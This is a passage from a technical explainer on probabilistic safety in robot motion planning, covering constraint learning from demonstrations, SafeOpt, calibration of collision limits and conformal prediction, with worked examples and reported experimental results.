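| GR00T-N1.6, V-shaped obstacle | 48% | 43% | 14% | 42% | 72% | 75% |
| π0.5, packing cans | 4.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| π0.5, sauce into a bin | 20.2% | 19.1% | 17.9% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
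| π0.5, hammers into a bin | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13% | 27% | 36% |
| π0.5, mugs off a shelf | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The weights mattered most for the V-shaped obstacle, where the push often failed to find a way round, and for the handover. In the handover, the obstacle stood where the two arms had to meet, and methods that only push often sent the arms to opposite sides of it. The results for π0.5, which had not seen these four tasks in training, are much weaker. On the shelf task, collisions rose ninefold compared with the policy alone, which never completed the task and may have collided less because it rarely reached in among the mugs. On a real arm with a mug in its way, BayesFP cut the share of runs with a collision from 98 to 6 per cent.

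Sirigiri and colleagues prove that a large enough b concentrates the posterior on trajectories that nearly satisfy the constraints at nearly the lowest cost. The proof applies to the cost J as the program computes it, which ignores any object missing from the depth camera's map. The method also needs a policy that sometimes generates motions the constraint allows. If the policy never generates a path around the obstacle, the weights carry little information and the method relies on the push alone, which can produce movements unlike any demonstration. Building the map for each new plan slowed π0.5 from about 30 to 15 updates per second.

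### What a person can inspect

In GPMP2, an engineer can print every term of the total cost. Suppose the left path around the pallet has a smoothness cost of 0.8 and an obstacle cost of 0.2, and the right path has 0.3 and 2.7. The right path is smoother, but the planner rejects it because it runs too close to the pallet. The engineer can also find which state and which part of the robot account for most of the 2.7, then change the weight and plan again.

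The posterior can also show alternative paths, if the algorithm keeps them. GPMP2 returns a single trajectory. *Efficient Iterative Proximal Variational Inference Motion Planning* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) infers a normal distribution over trajectories, which shows how far the robot could deviate around one path. The distribution's width depends partly on a temperature setting that trades lower cost against more spread, and because it has a single peak, it cannot present left and right as separate options. A set of particles can represent both, but a small set may miss one. In the earlier example, the right path has a posterior probability of 12 per cent, so eight independent samples would miss it 36 per cent of the time.

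When the prior is a neural policy, an engineer can interpret only part of the total. They can still see how much each obstacle contributes to J and rerun the planner without that obstacle. But the probability the policy assigns to a trajectory is computed from millions of weights or more, and it cannot be separated into terms such as smoothness or distance to the goal. It also does not show whether the training data covered the situation.

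In one experiment on the real arm, Sirigiri and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations in which a person put an object into either of two mugs, and then instructed the policy to use the right-hand one. It did so in 72 per cent of runs. After they added a constraint that forbade the left-hand mug, it chose correctly every time. The constraint term accounts for the improvement, but the posterior does not explain why the policy had failed to follow the instruction in the other 28 per cent.

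## Learning constraints and preferences that nobody wrote down

In the experiment with the two mugs, Sirigiri and colleagues knew which rule the policy was breaking and added it by hand. But many rules exist only in people's habits. Nobody tells a delivery robot to stay off the white carpet in a lobby, because everyone who works there walks around it. A robot can learn such a rule by watching people, since someone who takes a longer route probably has a reason.

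Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for that reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour, whereas IRL starts from demonstrations and finds a reward that would explain them. Usually many rewards fit. If every place in the building had the same reward, for example, no demonstration could count as a mistake. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, credit Ramachandran and Amir with the Bayesian version, published in 2007, which keeps all the candidates and gives each a posterior probability:

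p(reward | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | reward) × p(reward)

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. A common one gives each path a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward), which assumes that people mostly choose well and rarely make large mistakes. The factor β describes how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the paths are random, so the robot can't learn anything from the demonstrations.

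### Inferring a rule from a detour

Suppose the prior probability that the lobby carpet is forbidden is 20 per cent. If it is forbidden, a person walking to the lift always takes the detour around it. If it is allowed, the probability of a detour is only 10 per cent. After one detour, the posterior probability that the carpet is forbidden is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

A second, independent detour raises the probability to 96 per cent. But if both people avoided the carpet because it was wet that morning, the detours are not independent, and the second adds almost no evidence.

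The figure of 10 per cent depends on how much higher the detour's cost is than the direct route's. The exponential model gives it for β = 1 and a difference of 2.2. If the difference were 4.6, hardly anyone would take the detour without a reason, and observing one detour would raise the posterior to 96 per cent. With a difference of only 0.1, it would rise to 34 per cent.

A planner can limit the posterior probability of breaking a rule just as it limits the probability of a collision. If the limit is 5 per cent, it may cross the carpet only if the probability that the carpet is forbidden is at most 5 per cent. In the table, people who know the rule still break it 2 per cent of the time, and this assumption hardly changes the figures for the detours.

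| What the robot has seen | Probability that the carpet is forbidden | May the robot cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | no |
| One detour | 71% | no |
| Two detours | 96% | no |
| One crossing | 0.6% | yes |
| One crossing and one detour | 5.2% | no |

The allowance for slips matters most after a crossing. Without it, one careless visitor would reduce the probability to exactly zero, and later detours could never raise it.

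With this limit, the robot stays off the carpet even before it has seen anyone, so the detours do not change its route. They do matter when no route meets the limit. Suppose the only alternative is a corridor with a 30 per cent chance of being private. The carpet is less risky than the corridor until the robot sees the first detour, and riskier afterwards. Since neither route meets the limit, the robot should ask someone if possible.

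### A posterior over forbidden places

A robot that has learned only a penalty for crossing the carpet will still cross it if the detour is long enough, because a larger term in the reward can always outweigh the penalty. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* therefore separates constraints from the reward. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it takes the reward as known and learns the constraints.

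Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced BICRL, a Bayesian method for inferring constraints from demonstrations. Its main inputs are the demonstrations and a model of the task with separate states, such as the cells of a floor map. It outputs a posterior over which cells are forbidden and how large the penalty is for entering one. A map with 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of allowed and forbidden cells, so BICRL has to sample them.

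A typical sampler changes one label at a time. In the carpet example, "forbidden" has a prior times likelihood of 0.2 and "allowed" has 0.08. The sampler always accepts a switch from "allowed" to "forbidden", because "forbidden" is more probable. It accepts the reverse switch with probability 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. In the long run it spends 1 / 1.4, or about 71 per cent, of its steps on "forbidden", which matches the posterior probability from Bayes' rule. With 100 cells the procedure is the same, but the program must recompute the likelihood of the demonstrations after each proposed change.

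BICRL can learn from fragments of demonstrations, even unconnected pairs of states and actions, and it allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints, and therefore safer policies, than earlier methods that return a single estimate. A robot could also use the posterior to choose which demonstration to request next. In the lobby, it would ask about the carpet, at 71 per cent, before a staircase, at 99 per cent, because it is less certain about the carpet.

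*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a variant, PBICRL, in which an expert states which demonstrations are better than others. PBICRL samples which features in a known list are constraints and how large their penalties are, rather than labelling cells. It then returns the most probable combination.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sampling constraint sets in continuous spaces takes too much computation, so researchers have validated BICRL mainly on discrete states. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a variational approximation, VICRL, for continuous states with many dimensions. But *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that methods using such an approximation then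 keep only its mean, which discards the links between hypotheses. If exactly one half of the carpet is forbidden and the robot does not know which, the mean gives each half a 50 per cent chance of being forbidden. If the robot then learns that the left half is allowed, it cannot work out from the mean that the right half is forbidden.

### Regions with uncertain edges

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) represents forbidden regions for robots in continuous spaces as boxes with unknown edges. The method assumes that each demonstration is approximately locally optimal, meaning no small change would noticeably lower its cost without breaking a constraint. If a demonstrated path bends where a straight line would have a lower cost, and no known constraint explains the bend, a forbidden region must begin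 there.

The likelihood is 1 for every hypothesized set of edges that makes the demonstrations locally optimal and 0 for all others. Applying Bayes' rule therefore removes the inconsistent hypotheses and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The program finds the consistent hypotheses by repeatedly searching for the largest remaining block of them and setting it aside, until none remain. Chou and colleagues prove that this search ends in finite time and misses no consistent hypothesis if the true region is a union of boxes.

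Suppose a demonstration shows that a forbidden strip begins 1 m from a wall, but its far edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4 m from the wall. A path at 3.9 m has a 5 per cent chance of being inside the strip, so a planner with a 5 per cent limit may use it. A planner that must rule out any chance of entering the strip has to stay beyond 4 m, and finds no path if a shelf stands at 3.95 m. If the robot then touches the obstacle at 2.5 m, the far edge must lie between 2.5 and 4 m, and the closest path that the 5 per cent limit allows moves to 3.93 m.

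Chou and colleagues' planner makes this calculation for all the edges at once. It searches for a path and a set of hypotheses under which that path is safe, and requires the set to contain at least 95 per cent of the probability. The resulting path is guaranteed to meet this limit under the current belief, although a better path may exist. After each observation, the planner updates the belief and plans again. For robot arms and other systems with complicated constraints, it uses a finite sample of hypotheses, and the guarantee no longer applies.

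The experiments compared this planner with more cautious and more optimistic ones. For the loaded quadrotor, the cautious planner enforced as many sampled constraints as it could. For the maze, the cautious planner entered only regions that the demonstrations had shown to be safe.

| Task | Measure | Planner with belief | Cautious planner | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a load of unknown weight | average number of violations | 0.54 | 1.30 | 9.10 |
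| Quadrotor in a maze | control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 | 5.51 |
| Seven-joint arm beside a shelf | path length | 8.2 rad | not tested | 143.3 rad |

In the first task, a single demonstration left both the limit on control effort and part of the obstacle's extent uncertain. The planner chose a route over everything the obstacle might cover, which risked exceeding the limit, and prepared other routes in case the limit turned out to be lower. In the maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but left a total of 30 of their edges unknown. The planner avoided a gap that one demonstration suggested was blocked, while the optimistic planner explored it.

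For both quadrotor tasks, Chou and colleagues sampled the true constraints from the planner's own belief. The experiments therefore test how well the planner uses a correct belief, but not whether demonstrations lead to one.

In the arm experiment, two demonstrations had revealed part of a shelf, which the program represented as one box. On its way around the shelf, the arm bumped into another box that no demonstration had shown. No single box could fit both the demonstrations and the contact, so the program added a second one to its model and planned a wider path. Without the demonstrations and the box model, the arm moved 18.2 radians instead of 8.2, because it had to bump into the shelf several more times to locate it. The experiment covered only one task, and planning took between 5 and 20 minutes.

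### Constraints without a fixed shape

Boxes describe shapes like trees poorly, so *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaces them with a GP that predicts a constraint value at each point. Zero marks the boundary, and positive values mark forbidden points.

The demonstrations contain no such values, so the program must derive them. For each time step, it tests whether the path could be locally optimal without the unknown constraint. If it could not, the robot must have been touching the boundary, and the constraint value there is zero. The program infers which way the boundary faces from the direction in which the path would otherwise have improved. It keeps only the points where this direction is unambiguous and trains the GP on both the zeros and the directions. A penalty makes the GP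 less likely to mark the demonstrated paths as forbidden.

The planner, GP-CCRRT, grows a search tree like the chance-constrained RRT described earlier, but calculates risk differently. For every new node, it uses the GP to compute the joint distribution of the constraint values along the whole path from the start. This is a normal distribution with one dimension per point on the path, and a standard numerical routine gives the probability that all the values are below zero. The calculation includes the correlation between points, so it avoids the union bound's overestimate of risk.

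Chou and colleagues measured how often the learned constraint misclassified a state. The table compares the GP's mean prediction, a cautious version that requires the prediction to be two standard deviations below zero, and two alternatives. GP-CCRRT uses the joint probability rather than the cautious version, but both use the same uncertainty.

| Task | Demonstrations | GP mean, wrongly safe | Cautious GP, wrongly safe | Cautious GP, wrongly unsafe | Boxes, wrongly safe | Neural network, wrongly safe |
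|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0% | 3.5% | 22.6% | 52.7% |
| Car on hilly ground | 9 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 64.8% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.2% | 0.19% | 86.6% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.6% | 0.004% | 31.4% | 14.9% | 23.4% |
| Planar arm with three joints | 50 | 1.4% | 0.01% | 70.6% | 17.2% | 15.0% |

The boxes were perfect only where the program was given their number, two, in advance. The cautious GP almost never classified a forbidden state as safe, but in three of the five tasks it closed off well over half of the safe space. The GP returns to high uncertainty far from any demonstrated contact, so the robot stays close to where demonstrators have been. Chou and colleagues consider this caution sensible but also a limitation, because it may restrict the robot needlessly.

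With a required safety probability of 90 per cent, planning took between one and a half and three minutes on average. The article shows five plans for the car, six for the quadrotor at the tree and two for the arm. All 11 car and quadrotor plans avoided the true forbidden region. If each plan had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, all 11 would be safe 31 per cent of the time, so the result is compatible with the required probability, but 11 plans are too few to confirm it.

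The probability also depends on the strong assumptions that the true constraint resembles a function drawn from the GP, that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, and that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. The last assumption held in these experiments because an optimisation program generated the demonstrations. People's paths are less exact, and a bend caused by inattention could look like the edge of an obstacle.

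### Terrain that no demonstration covered

Demonstrations don't show whether people would avoid a hazard they never encountered. Ellis and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated ground robot. A person steered it almost entirely along asphalt in an area with some grass and no mud, and the robot then had to drive through areas with mud.

Risk-averse Bayesian reward learning gives each of the three terrains a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. This makes 4³ = 64 possible reward functions, few enough to calculate the posterior probability of each directly. The uniform prior excludes the four functions in which all terrains have the same weight. An alternative prior favours some terrains over others.

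The program then measures the uncertainty in each terrain's weight using normalised entropy, which is 0 if one value is certain and 1 if all four are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the worst weight, −2. Otherwise it gets the posterior mean. The planner receives a single cost map, so it doesn't have to evaluate 64 reward functions while driving.

The comparison method, maximum entropy IRL, finds a single best-fitting set of weights. No demonstration contained mud, so the weight for mud stayed at its starting value of 0. The weight for grass ended at −0.30 because the demonstrator had avoided grass. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass.

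| | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the route in mud, test 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% |
| Share of the route in mud, test 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Share of the route in mud, test 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Path length, test 1 | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| Path length, test 2 | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| Path length, test 3 | 455 | 493 | 465 |

The Bayesian versions spent less time in mud in every test, though their path in the second was more than 60 per cent longer. The improvement came from averaging over the unknown weight for mud, which was enough to make mud less attractive than grass. With the uniform prior, the average was −0.69. The rule for uncertain terrain had no effect on mud, because it assigns the worst weight only when the entropy exceeds 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one.

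Under the uniform prior, lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have triggered the rule for both mud and grass. Both would then have received a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass. The useful range for the threshold was narrow because the demonstrations provided little information about either terrain.

Each result is an average of five simulated runs. The robot had a map in advance, and the simulator supplied correct terrain labels. The method also needs a named category for the new terrain. If a robot's camera software labelled mud as asphalt, the robot would give the mud asphalt's weight, which is the most favourable.

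### From demonstrations to readable programs

Some rules, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size", are more complicated than a forbidden area. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such rules as short Python programs that turn a scene description into goals, an ordering and constraints for a planner. Its system, RIR, learns from one to three demonstrations without verbal instruction. A vision-language model generates candidate programs, a planner scores them, and the model revises them using the scores.

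The scoring extends the reasoning about the carpet. A detour counts as evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct plan was available, so the planner also generates alternatives the demonstrator could have chosen. It also checks how specific each rule is. If only 2 per cent of the reasonable ways to move a mug happen to keep it upright, a single upright demonstration raises the probability of an "upright" rule from 10 to 85 per cent.

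Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR on 35 simulated sorting tasks and then on four long tasks with a real Franka arm. On the arm, RIR found the intended rule in three of the four tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. In new scenes, the planned behaviour met the demonstrator's goal 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. The physical arm also missed or dropped objects, which these rates do not count.

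For the simulated tasks, people also watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote down what they thought the rule was. RIR matched their accuracy when it was scored as correct if any of its five best programs was right, and exceeded it when ten were allowed. People had only one answer each, so the comparison favours RIR, but it suggests that the correct rule is often among the leading candidates even when it is not first.

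RIR nevertheless keeps only the program with the highest weight. If "put the mugs on the shelf" has a weight of 70 per cent and "put the blue objects on the shelf" has 30 per cent, the robot acts on the first without asking which is right. The weights only compare the available candidates, like the posterior over motions in the last section, so a planner cannot safely use them to enforce a 5 per cent limit.

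### Finding a limit by trial

Sometimes no demonstrator knows the limit. An engineer may know that a vehicle can take a corner at 1 m/s, but not how much faster it can go before its wheels slide. Bayesian optimisation with a GP can search for that limit in few tests. But Zhou and colleagues describe a common rule that chooses the next test by combining each setting's predicted value with its uncertainty. It may choose a high speed because the result is uncertain, and so make the vehicle slide.

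SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, restricts which settings the robot can test. It begins with at least one setting that an engineer knows to be safe. For every other setting, the algorithm uses the GP to calculate a lower bound, which is the predicted value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A setting belongs to the safe set only if its lower bound is above the safety threshold. The robot tests a setting from this set that may be the best one or may help to enlarge the set. The algorithm then updates the GP with the result, and the set usually grows.

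For the vehicle, the safety score measures the remaining grip, and a negative score means it is sliding. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the bandwidth is 1 m/s, the noise variance is 0.01, and the lower bound is two standard deviations below the prediction.

| Tests so far | Highest speed in the safe set |
|---|---|
| Score of 2 at 1 m/s | 1.82 m/s |
| Then a score of 1.8 at 1.8 m/s | 2.50 m/s |
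| Or instead a score of 0.5 at 1.8 m/s | 1.93 m/s |

The vehicle can try almost 2.5 m/s after a good second result, but it can hardly increase its speed after a poor one, even though it has not yet slid.

The guarantee says that, with high probability, no test falls below the threshold. It depends on several conditions:

- The starting setting must really be safe.
- The true function must be as smooth as the kernel assumes. The original algorithm also requires a known limit on how quickly the function can change.
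- The measurement noise must stay within the assumed bounds.
- The lower bound must be wide enough to hold for all settings and all tests at once, which generally takes more than two standard deviations.
- The function must stay the same between tests, so a worn tyre or a wet floor can invalidate it.

Smoothness is the hardest of these to check. If the engineer assumes a bandwidth of 2 m/s instead of 1, the first test puts every speed up to 2.65 m/s in the safe set. That is faster than the original example allowed after two tests, and only the assumption has changed. Tyres can also lose grip abruptly, which a smooth kernel does not predict.

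Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause applied SafeOpt to a real quadrotor in 2016. Starting from a controller that worked poorly but safely, the algorithm tuned the controller's settings automatically. It treated a setting as safe if its performance score stayed above a minimum, so the constraint did not describe particular dangers such as a collision. SafeOpt also explores only outward from settings already classified as safe, so it will not reach a better controller that lies beyond a band of unsafe settings.

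### Reading and correcting a learned constraint

An entry such as "carpet forbidden: 96 per cent" is easy to understand, and an engineer can trace it to two detours. Each hypothesis is a rule that a person can confirm or reject, so the posterior is useful for more than measuring uncertainty.

A correction can change how the robot should interpret earlier demonstrations. Suppose the person who made both detours says that the carpet is allowed and that they were only avoiding a wet patch, and that such statements are right 95 per cent of the time. If the program simply adds this statement to the other evidence, the probability that the carpet is forbidden falls from 96 to 57 per cent, and the robot still does not cross. But the wet patch explains the detours, so they no longer count as evidence for a rule. Starting again from the prior of 20 per cent, the statement reduces the probability to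 1.3 per cent, and the robot may cross. To discount the detours in this way, the program needs a record of which demonstrations support which constraint.

Other representations are harder to correct than a box, whose edges are distances that an engineer can change directly. A GP constraint has no named parts, but in two or three dimensions people can draw it as a map and correct it by adding a data point, which also changes the predictions nearby. They cannot draw such a map for an arm with seven joints. With a posterior over the weights of a neural network, an engineer can still plot the output for chosen situations, but no single weight represents the carpet, and changing the weights to permit it may change other constraints too.

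A list of named hypotheses can still be incomplete. If the program has no hypothesis about wet patches, it will attribute every detour around a wet patch to a rule about the carpet. In the shelf experiment, the arm detected its missing obstacle because the contact was inconsistent with every possible single box. The softer likelihood in the carpet example rules out no hypothesis, so a wrong list produces a confident posterior without warning.

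None of the experiments by Chou, Ellis, Zandonati and their colleagues tested whether people can find and correct a wrong constraint. Participants in the RIR study interpreted demonstrations but were not asked to check the programs RIR inferred.

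## When the robot's probabilities are wrong

A planner that limits the probability of collision to 1 per cent calculates that probability from its own model. The vehicle's margin of 0.33 m from the obstacle depends on such a model. If the model is wrong, the vehicle may collide in far more than 1 per cent of runs, while the planner still reports that every path meets the limit.

### How a 1 per cent limit fails

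The table shows five possible errors and the collision probability that each would cause on its own. In every case, the vehicle drives as close to the obstacle as the planner allows.

| Error | Example | Actual collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | The map puts the obstacle at 2.0 m, but it stands at 1.6 m | 10% |
| Noise model with thin tails | The errors have the assumed standard deviation but follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom | 1.4% |
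| Missing hypothesis | The obstacle is a person, who steps half a metre towards the lane in 5% of runs | 5.4% |
| Approximate inference | A mean-field approximation ignores a correlation of 0.8 and so reports only 60% of the true standard deviation | 8% |
| Changed environment | Fog doubles the standard deviation of the sensor's errors | 7% |

More readings gradually correct a wrong prior. With the wrong map, the collision probability falls from 10 per cent after one reading to 3.7 per cent after nine. But no number of readings can make up for a missing hypothesis, because its prior probability is zero.

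Thin tails do more harm at smaller limits. With a limit of 0.01 per cent, the same t-distribution gives a collision probability of 0.38 per cent, which is 38 times the limit.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an engineer has the model predict regions that should each contain the true outcome with probability 1 − δ, then counts how often new outcomes fall outside them. With δ = 1 per cent, a calibrated model has about 100 such violations in 10,000 test cases. If there are 300, the ratio of observed to expected violations is 3, and the model is overconfident. A ratio below 1 means the model is too cautious.

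*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) calculated this ratio for models of human driving, using the highD data set of car trajectories filmed by drones above German motorways. Each model received two seconds of a car's path and predicted the region where the car would go next. A violation meant the car left that region within two seconds, the time before a robot would replan. Prediction was easier than in real driving because the training data contained close matches for every test situation and the models were given each car's target lane.

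Even so, the Gaussian model was roughly calibrated only for limits of 1 per cent and above. At much lower limits, the predicted probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. Quantile regression, which fits the region directly without assuming a shape for the distribution, was more accurate than the Gaussian for limits above 10 per cent but quickly became unreliable below that.

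Cheng and colleagues argue that a 1 per cent limit is far too loose for traffic, although the results above do not show such a limit failing. A car allowed a 1 per cent chance of violating its safety condition in each ten-second plan could do so about every 17 minutes, or about every three hours at 0.1 per cent. They estimate that human drivers stay below one in ten million and call for limits of one in 100 million. For quantile regression, the data needed grew in inverse proportion to the limit, so reaching one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

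### A cautious prior for unfamiliar places

At less extreme limits, a robot can compensate for some of these errors by using a prior that makes it careful wherever it has little data. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, did this for a radio-controlled car that had to reach a goal in an unmapped building as fast as possible. A conventional safe planner always keeps enough visible free space ahead to stop, so it slows the car from 4 to 1 m/s at a blind corner, even though corridors nearly always continue around the corner.

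The car could infer this from an accurate prior over building maps, but nobody has one. Assuming that every map is equally likely and each cell is independent of the others doesn't help, because seeing one part of a corridor then provides no information about the next. Richter and colleagues therefore had the program learn the probability of a future collision directly from four features of each possible action: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average visible range ahead, the length of the straight free path, and the car's speed at the end.

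The training examples came from a simulator. The program placed the car at a random position in a known map, picked an action and searched for a way to continue for another six metres. If it found none, it labelled the example a collision. For a new action, the estimated collision probability is

f = (a + Σ kᵢyᵢ) / (a + b + Σ kᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if example i was a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight kᵢ is large if the example's features are close to those of the new action and zero if they are far apart, so the sum of the weights is the effective number of relevant examples. The numbers a and b represent the prior as imaginary collisions and imaginary safe outcomes, and they add up to 5. If the car could still stop within the visible free space, a is zero; otherwise it is positive.

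Suppose a = 4 and b = 1 for an action that is too fast for the car to stop. In a familiar corridor with 100 relevant examples, one of them a collision, the estimated collision probability is 5 / 105, or 4.8 per cent. In a forest with only 0.1 relevant examples and no collisions, it is 4 / 5.1, or 78 per cent. If the car slows enough to stop in time, a becomes zero and so does the forest estimate. The planner adds a penalty to the travel time in proportion to this probability. If the penalty is large enough, the planner chooses the slower action in the forest.

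In 25 simulated corridor maps, the car drove about 80 per cent faster than with the conventional planner and reached the goal every time. The prior made little difference there because the training data came from similar corridors. With a very low penalty, however, the car crashed in every trial, so the method's safety also depends on the penalty.

The prior mattered on 25 maps that combined corridors with forest, when the program had data only from corridors. The car succeeded in all 25 trials with the cautious prior, but in only 12 per cent with almost no prior. With so weak a prior, the program estimated a collision probability of about 50 per cent for every action in the forest, so the planner chose the fastest. Even with the cautious prior, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent, given only 25 trials.

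On the real car, the learned planner crossed a cluttered laboratory in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 for the conventional one. In a university building with corridors and large open areas, the effective number of examples dropped from about 100 to zero in the open areas, where the car relied on the prior. The car reached its top speed in the building, 8.2 m/s, in a separate successful trial.

The fallback works only if the features show that a place is unfamiliar. A corridor with a wet floor can have the same four features as a dry one, so the program would count the dry examples as relevant and let the car drive too fast. The stopping rule also relies on visible free space staying free, which it may not if people are moving around.

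### Estimating confidence in a model of a person

People are hard to predict even in familiar places, because they react to things the robot has not detected. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built a system that keeps checking whether its model of a person still fits the person's behavior. Their robot is a small quadcopter that shares a room with someone walking to a known goal.

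The prediction uses the exponential choice model from the last section. Each step has a probability proportional to exp(−β × path length), where the path length is the distance to the goal if the person takes that step. With a large β, the model predicts that the person will walk almost straight to the goal. Fisac and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the robot's model rather than as the person's reliability, because a person who seems irrational may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

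The system stores a probability for each of about ten values of β. After every observed step, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and averages the predictions over all the values.

Suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, with equal prior probabilities. The person can walk straight on or step aside, which makes the path 0.3 m longer. The probability of a step aside is 4.7 per cent if β is 10 and 49.6 per cent if it is 0.05. After one step aside, the probability that β is 0.05 rises from 50 to 91 per cent. The predicted probability of another step aside rises from 27 to 46 per cent, so the quadcopter needs to leave more room. If the person then takes four steps straight on, the probability that β is 0.05 falls to 45 per cent. The real system also gives observations less weight as they age.

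The planner rejects any position where the probability of hitting the person is above 1 per cent. To save time, it uses the highest probability at any single moment as its estimate for the whole trajectory. This estimate is the lower end of the range given earlier, so it can underestimate the risk. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on frequent replanning to reduce the danger.

For the experiments, 16 people each walked through three setups. The researchers then replayed the recorded walks while simulating the quadcopter in the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with a high-confidence one, whose β was fixed at 10, and a low-confidence one, whose β was fixed at 0.05.

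| Setup | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct walk to a known goal | similar for all three | no clear benefit from adapting |
| Same walk around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map | adaptive robot usually kept the greatest distance | adaptive robot faster than both |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | similar for all three | adaptive robot several seconds faster than both |

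In the coffee-spill setup, the person left the straight path for a reason the model could not represent. In one illustrated example, the high-confidence robot kept its course and came dangerously close to the person, the low-confidence robot made a large detour, and the adaptive robot moved slightly aside.

Fisac and colleagues report the closest distances and travel times as box plots but give no count of collisions, so the experiment does not show whether the 1 per cent limit held. The two fixed values are also extremes, and a moderate one might have done better than either. The walks were recordings, so the people walking could not react to the quadcopter.

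A low β shows that the model fits badly but not why. The robot doesn't learn that there is a spill, so it may make the same mistake with the next person. It also has to see the person take at least one surprising step before it becomes more careful, which may be too late if the person is already close.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction doesn't require a correct model of the errors. An engineer runs the predictor on cases that it was not trained on, records how large each error was and sorts the errors by size. For k errors and a permitted error rate δ, the margin is the error with rank

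p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.4 m, the robot stays at least 0.4 m away from where it predicts a person will be.

If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 95 per cent. This holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor predictor, although a poor predictor needs a larger margin. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means the order of the old and new cases carries no information.

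Small error rates need many runs. A rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99, and with exactly 99 the engineer has to use the largest error among them. A rate of one in 100 million needs almost 100 million runs. The 95 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true coverage typically differs from that average by about two percentage points.

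Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used such margins to steer a car through a crossing with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. A neural network predicted the pedestrians' paths, and the car replanned twice a second. The planner limited the total error rate to 5 per cent by allowing 0.17 per cent at each of 30 time steps. The margin for each step was therefore the second-largest prediction error in 1,500 calibration runs.

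The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs, which suggests a true rate below 5 per cent. But this does not fully test the method covered by the proof, because Lindemann and colleagues changed it. For each prediction distance, they used the smallest of the margins calculated at different times, and they let the planner violate the margin when it could not find a plan otherwise. In a separate simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed within regions whose guaranteed coverage was only 95 per cent, probably because of the union bound over the time steps.

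### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction also works when the possible outcomes are options on a list. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that use a large language model to choose their next step. If someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which one they mean. KnowNo works as follows:

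1. The language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

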